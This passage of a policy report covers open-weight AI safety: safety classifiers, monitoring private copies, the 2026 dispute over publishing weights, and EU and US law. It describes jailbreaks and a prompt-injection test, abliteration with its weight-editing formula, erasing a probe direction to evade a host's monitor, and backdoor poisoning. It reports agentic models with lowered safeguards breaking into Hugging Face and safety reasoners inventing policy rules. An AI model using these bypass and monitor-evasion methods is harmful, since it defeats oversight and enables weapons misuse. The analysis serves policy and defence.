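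OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these reasoning models. The models also need considerable time and computing power because they write out their reasoning. Internally, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that goes to Safety Reasoner, and sometimes lets the review finish after the user has received an answer. Even so, safety reasoning accounted for up to 16% of total computation in some launches. A small operator could follow the same approach, but a review that finishes after the answer is sent can't stop the first harmful answer.

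An attacker can also write text meant to influence the classifier. In one chat test, a user's message tries to make the model say "access granted" against the operator's instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the original gpt-oss models. OpenAI considers this less important because it doesn't recommend the models for chatting with users. But a monitor still reads what users write. The test doesn't measure how well the models classify hostile text under a policy, so an operator should test that separately.

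The reasoning can include invented rules that aren't in the operator's policy. It is useful for finding out why a policy gives odd results, but an operator shouldn't ban someone based on it alone.

The models can run entirely on private hardware. Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives a one-line command for running each size, so a hospital could check conversations without sending them to another company. OpenAI published the weights under a licence that allows modification, and its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, explains how to write a policy. OpenAI's internal test remains private. ToxicChat and the 2022 moderation set are public, but OpenAI's report omits the internal policies the company adapted for them, so outsiders can repeat those tests only approximately. OpenAI called the release a research preview, and no later version appears to have followed.

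### Evidence from the outside world

When an operator doesn't monitor a private copy, outsiders may still learn about it from an incident or its user's other activities. In February 2025, OpenAI reported a surveillance tool, built on Meta's open model Llama, that collected anti-Chinese posts on social media as they appeared. GZERO Media's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* explains that OpenAI found it because the developers also used OpenAI's tools to debug their code.

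In a similar case in 2026, Anthropic found that a military researcher in China had used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets. He had connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic could see this only because he was also using Claude. As open models get better at programming, fewer people will need a closed model for such work, and investigators will have fewer chances to discover it.

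Investigators can also learn from equipment they seize. Governments and United Nations panels have long reconstructed weapons programmes from recovered hardware. A seized computer might contain the model's weights, the user's modifications and perhaps a record of the prompts. A fingerprint could then link the model to its original release. This usually happens after the harm, but it can help identify other users of the same modified copy.

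Internet scans can find some private models before an incident. A program that runs a model often accepts requests through a network port. If the owner leaves that port open to the internet, a scanner can connect to it and may be able to list the installed models. Scans miss installations behind a firewall and reveal little about how the exposed ones are used. The person misusing an exposed server may also not be its owner, since Anthropic includes attacks on other people's AI gateways and agents among the methods of opportunistic criminals. Scans are therefore probably most useful for warning owners to close the port.

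Researchers can report weaknesses too, but the developer can't correct the copies that people have already downloaded. Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to bypass its safeguards and produce instructions for making weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot about this, but had not heard back when CBS News reported the case.

### Responsibility and the person running the compute

Dan Balsam of Goodfire argues that responsibility for an open model's safety lies with whoever runs the compute. This makes sense for a host, which can see the traffic and stop it. It also gives businesses that run their own models a reason to monitor their employees and agents. It offers no protection against someone who runs a model at home to cause harm, because the person responsible is the attacker.

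Responsibility is less clear when a customer rents processors and installs the model himself. In one case from Anthropic's report, a team developing software for an attack-drone swarm rented a machine to train its own model. The company that owned the machine was literally running the compute, but such companies may know little more than who paid and how much capacity the customer used. To see the prompts, they would have to inspect the rented machine, which would remove the privacy that some customers rent one to get.

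How much a duty on hosts would achieve depends partly on how many people use them. Citing Mozilla's survey, Krikorian (2026) writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work. Neither that figure nor download counts show how much of this work runs on hosts rather than private hardware, but hardware requirements are a rough guide. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro probably go through a host, while smaller models can run on a laptop. Monitoring by hosts would therefore cover much of the use of the most capable open models, at least until smaller ones are as capable.

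Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argues that cutting off access affects only a laboratory's own customers, and that the people Anthropic's chief executive worries about were never customers. The cases in Anthropic's report count against the second claim. Suspected Russian spies, weapons engineers and virologists all used Claude, and several went to considerable trouble to reach it from countries where it isn't available. But Anthropic can see only the people who used Claude, so its report can't show how many others chose a private model from the start.

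Some users switched to other models when Anthropic's safeguards stopped them. The operator of the scientists' platform sent refused requests to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic doesn't name these models or say whether they were open. Another researcher, planning experiments with bird flu, stayed with Claude but could get help only from its weakest models. Anthropic thinks these mostly saved him clerical work. Moving people to a less capable model can therefore reduce the harm, but the benefit shrinks as open models become nearly as capable as closed ones.

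How easily misusers can move from hosted models to private hardware may matter more than how accurately hosts detect them. Suppose 60 of every 100 misusers rely on hosts, the hosts catch 93% of them, and half of those caught continue on private hardware. The hosts would then stop about 28 people. Raising the detection rate to 99% would stop about two more, while reducing the share who continue from half to a quarter would stop about 14 more. These numbers are invented, and the real share who continue is unknown.

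Hosts can't control how good open models are or what hardware people own, but they can make it harder for customers they ban to move to another host by sharing information about them. Anthropic did something similar when it shared its findings on the scientists' platform with other affected laboratories. A host would need to be fairly sure of its evidence before sharing it, because a mistake could shut an innocent company out of several services at once.

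## Openness against misuse prevention: the dispute of 2026

Nobody can recall a released model or monitor every copy, so the decision to publish the weights matters more than most of what a developer does afterwards. In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face helped set off a public dispute among American AI companies over whether to publish weights.

### July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that AI agents broke into some of the company's internal systems over a weekend in the middle of that month. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and moved between clusters of servers. Staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. They first sent the logs to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack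 commands. Staff then ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished the analysis in hours, which they say would usually take days.

Several days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it had been running with lowered safeguards in an internal test, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

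Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration was considering sanctions and other action against Chinese laboratories. On 19 July, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and the August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories.

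On 27 July, Nvidia and 36 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open tools for defending software and AI agents. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam points out that alliance members are supposed to contribute research, code or models, while the letter's signatories only have to support a policy.

| Organisation | Letter | Alliance |
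|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face | Among the first 25 | Founding members |
| Meta | Among the first 25 | Not a member |
| Google, OpenAI | Signed on 25–26 July | Not members |
| Amazon | Signed by August | Joined on 4 August |
| EleutherAI | Signed by August | Member by October |
| Goodfire, Baseten | Signed by August | Not listed by October |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not listed by August | Member by October |
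| Anthropic | Did not sign | Not a member |

Also on 27 July, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He instead called for keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training on another model's answers), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

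Both sides oppose a general ban and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful distillation, but they disagree about when the government should act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants testers to look for dangerous abilities before anyone has used them to do harm.

Both also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models would increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei concedes that a ban would protect companies like his from competition but says this was never his goal.

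### What the alliance has published

On 4 August, the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence, and a working group would look for recurring failures and publish recommendations. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) gives examples of what it could recommend for agents that accidentally reach real systems, such as blocking network access by default or stopping the agent automatically when it is unclear what it is allowed to do. Either measure might have helped in July.

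SAFE was still a request for comments when the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, took over the alliance on 2 September. It was also the only proposal on the alliance's website at the time.

Members have published more software than policy. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists dozens of tools, though some existed before the alliance. Mistral released the weights of Shieldstral, a classifier that checks text and images for harmful content. Uber published parts of a system that records what its agents do, from prompt to result, in more than 200,000 sessions a day.

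These tools help operators who want to control their agents. But none of the tools on Nvidia's list is designed to keep a safeguard working when the owner of a model copy wants to remove it, which is the main problem with misuse of open models.

In October, a reporter asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether the alliance was more than a symbolic gesture. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), he pointed to the number of members and said hundreds more companies were waiting for approval. He also said Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the debate about new laws, so the alliance is partly a lobbying effort.

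### The case for openness

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. The Hugging Face case supports this in two ways. A company under attack may need a model that will read malicious code without refusing, and it may not want to send its credentials to another company. A closed provider could prevent refusals by vetting security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted model, but the attacked company's logs would still leave its servers.

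The case is weaker evidence that defenders need the most capable models to be open. GLM-5.2 was sufficient even though it was about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's short cyber tasks. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run it, which many smaller companies lack. Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready before an incident and adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

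Both sides can cite the attack as evidence. The attacking models were closed, so keeping weights private didn't protect Hugging Face. But OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards, and anyone can do that to an open model.

The second argument is that many people can examine an open model and find its flaws, as they do with open-source software. Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and the comparison with software has limits. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can point to the faulty line. The maintainers fix it, and users install the fix because the flaw puts them at risk. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, and someone who wants a model's help with an attack has no reason to install a version that refuses.

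Outsiders have still found serious problems in open models. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

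These tests only required sending prompts to the models, so researchers could have run them on a closed service too. Researchers need the weights to find out why a model behaves this way, or to retrain it. But much of the research in the earlier cases used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Goodfire's repairs to Olmo also needed the training data. The research benefit is therefore a strong argument for publishing small models with their data, but a weaker one for publishing a trillion-parameter model without its data.

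The third argument is that relying on a few closed suppliers creates single points of failure. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A company with its own copy of an open model could have kept working. Using several closed suppliers helps only if they don't all fail in the same way, and Hugging Face ran into safeguards from more than one provider.

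A popular open model can also spread a hidden fault to thousands of modified versions. Anthropic and AISI found that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain input sets off. The Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model, but that ruling one out may be impossible. However, users of an open model can at least keep the version they have tested, while the provider of a closed model can change it at any time.

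### The case for restraint

The signatories accept that release is irreversible. What they dispute is how much this should count. Suppose a developer could wait m months before releasing a model, and each month of delay costs users a benefit b. Let q be the probability that the release would cause serious harm H, and d the probability that someone discovers the danger during the wait and prevents the release. Waiting is worthwhile if

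q · d · H > m · b.

Suppose b is 1, H is 1,000 and q is 2%. If testers have a 50% chance of finding the danger, the left side is 10, which justifies a delay of up to ten months. If they have only a 5% chance, the left side is 1, which justifies a delay of at most one month. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to delay only if someone uses the time to test the model thoroughly.

The next argument is that people can remove the safeguards. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open models are "effectively meaningless". That is fair for refusals and separate filters, which a determined user can remove, but too strong for data filtering, since the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

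For less determined users, a developer's choices still make a large difference. In a 2025 evaluation using common jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, when running as an agent, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The Manhattan Institute concludes that open models aren't inherently less secure. This is right for the models as released but doesn't apply once someone modifies them.

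The most serious argument is that attackers may benefit before defenders can respond. Amodei worries, for example, that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as the best case.

The balance is probably better for defenders in software, where the same model can find a flaw and help fix it, and one fix can protect millions of users once they install it. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits took advantage of the delay between a fix's release and its installation. In July, the security company Sysdig described what it called the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from beginning to end. That agent also got in through a known vulnerability.

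Amodei claims only that it is "at least as likely" that broad access helps attackers more, and he wants testing before release to settle the question. Testing can't fully settle it, because a laboratory can measure whether a model writes exploits or explains how to modify a virus, but not how much harm follows. That depends on how quickly hospitals install updates and factories make vaccines. Thinking Machines addresses this in its second release question, which is whether the ecosystem is ready.

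### Why the two sides measure marginal risk differently

The marginal risk of a release, which OpenAI and Thinking Machines both considered, is a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

The second term, the harm that would occur without the release, is a guess, and much of the dispute is about that guess. Suppose a new open model would enable attacks that do 10 units of harm a month for 24 months. Suppose also that people who get around the safeguards of closed models already cause 4 of those 10 units each month, and that a competitor plans to publish an equally capable open model in three months.

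| Assumed situation without the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody else gives attackers this ability | 10 × 24 = 240 |
| Misuse of closed models continues, but there is no rival open model | (10 − 4) × 24 = 144 |
| Misuse of closed models continues, and the competitor publishes in three months | (10 − 4) × 3 = 18 |

The model is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is 13 times the lowest. Supporters of open models tend to reason as in the last row. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models, but says closing the weights doesn't stop determined attackers from finding powerful AI elsewhere. Supporters also subtract the attacks that defenders prevent by using the same model, which could make the total negative.

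Amodei's proposal is closer to the second row, because he wants the same tests for every developer. The competitor's model would also have to pass, so its release in three months would no longer be certain. A single company can't change its rivals' plans, but governments can if they agree on a common rule. This is why he says testing would have to be global and include China. An American rule alone would prevent much less harm, since users could download a similar Chinese model a few months later.

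The two sides also have different harms in mind. Attacks on software are common, and attackers already have good tools, so one more model may add little to what they can do. A pandemic is much less likely but could kill millions of people, and fewer tools for causing one are available. The signatories could be right about most cyberattacks and Amodei could be right about biological weapons, in which case a single judgement about all open models would be wrong for one of these harms.

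### When publishing a safety method helps attackers

Those who work on the safety of open models have a smaller version of the same problem, because some of what they publish is useful to attackers. Abliteration is the clearest example. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied how models refuse requests and found that, in 13 open models, refusal depended largely on a single direction in the activations. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, anyone can replace each matrix W that writes to those activations with

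W′ = W − r(rᵀW).

This removes the part of W's output that lies along r. For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8) and the output is (2, 3), the part along r has length 3.6. Subtracting it leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which has no component in the refusal direction. The finding showed researchers how shallow refusal training is, but it also gave others an easy way to undo it.

A dataset of hazardous material can help attackers more directly. The public Forget set that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks contains only proxy material, so publishing it was reasonable. A similar dataset on real weapons would spare an attacker the most resource-intensive part of the work.

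Filters carry some of the same risk. A list of blocked terms reveals little that a textbook doesn't, but a good classifier that helps developers find and discard dangerous documents could also help someone collect them.

A published probe lets an attacker practice evading a host's monitor. An attacker might also use it to tamper with a model before uploading it, by erasing the probe's direction from the weights with the same calculation used in abliteration. If a host then offered the model, it might still behave badly without being detected, because the monitor would find no signal along that direction.

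When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they tell the developer privately and publish the details once there is a fix. With an open model, waiting for a fix protects only users who will update. After Mindgard got Kimi 2.6 to give weapons instructions, the company publicly described its general approach, which was to convince the model that it was running in a test environment. The disclosure warns businesses that use Kimi, but it also gives attackers an idea to try.

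| Material | Value to researchers | Value to attackers | Partial publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard dataset | Repeating tests and attacks | Ready-made training text | Publish a harmless substitute; share the rest with vetted laboratories |
| Filter | Checking what the developer removed | Finding the same documents elsewhere | Publish the method, error rates and amount removed |
| Probe | Measuring its mistakes | Practising evasion | Publish the method and error rates, but not the working direction |
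| Flaw in a model | Confirming it and warning users | A tested way past the safeguards | Publish its severity; give hosts the details |

Base Labs has promised full publication, which lets anyone check the work, including students and small groups that would never get through a vetting process. Withholding work also makes it easy to hide weak results. Outsiders can't check Moonshot's figures on hacking or the weapons tests behind Inkling's release, and they can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety.

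Withholding still seems better for the few items that would save an attacker a lot of work, provided the developer states what it withheld and lets an independent body such as AISI examine it. Most methods, code and error rates don't fall into this group. In practice the two camps behave much alike. The alliance proposes to keep incident reports confidential and publish only the lessons, while Anthropic and AE Studio published the code for GRAM.

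### Three proposals

The mandatory tests Amodei proposes would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and would exempt less capable models such as those from universities and startups. The law firm Mishcon de Reya agrees that rules should depend on capability and risk rather than on openness alone, but it warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

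The proposal leaves the most important details open, including which versions of a model to test and what counts as failure. Tests of an open model should include fine-tuned versions, as OpenAI's did. A fixed limit would eventually block every capable open model unless safeguards improve, while a limit based on existing models would keep rising.

Hedlin argues that American leadership in open models would be good for global safety, and proposes public funding for safer ones. The industry letter also asks for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for shared datasets and evaluation tools. Public money could make up for the weak commercial incentive to develop safeguards. A government could fund only models whose developers filter the training data, publish tamper tests and release enough data for others to trace unwanted behaviour.

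This would help honest users more than it would stop attackers, who can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. A subsidised model would also have to compete on price. A report by two congressional committees, described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress protect American laboratories from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, if they commit to publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule. The laboratories want this protection, known as a safe harbour, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Each open model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

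A schedule would help companies plan, and the evaluation would give the public a check that voluntary releases don't guarantee. But the two could conflict if a model failed its evaluation shortly before the deadline. The proposal also calls for releases strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives. Such a model would exceed what people can already download, so its developer couldn't defend the release by pointing to an equally capable one. The evaluators would have to show that the model is safe in absolute terms, or accept some added risk to compete with China. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow.

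### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the documentation duty, but not the other two, if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's design and use.

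The waiver doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models above this threshold must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. A common estimate of the number of operations is 6 × parameters × tokens. For a *Deep Ignorance* model, that is 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²², roughly 1/440 of the threshold.

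This is fairly close to what Amodei wants, but parts of the Act are poorly suited to open models. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that has no effect on existing copies. Under its July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, and abliteration uses almost none.

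The United States has a voluntary federal review of new frontier models before release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that open models from American companies were exempt. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not published the framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Open models need review before release more than closed models do, because the developer of a closed model can still fix a problem that the reviewer missed.

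American policy has concentrated on China instead. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect weights that are already public.

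The government has been more cautious about American companies that use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, but have not restricted the models. The congressional report that Uren describes also recommends building up an American alternative. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks and notes that the companies it examined were already taking precautions. DoorDash, for example, treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

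On 24 November, a White House official said that the administration's long-standing policy was "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. In December, Huang told a congressional committee that both open and closed models need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* points out that no legislation yet exists to guide such releases, and that anyone who rents enough computing power can already download from Hugging Face a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without its guardrails.
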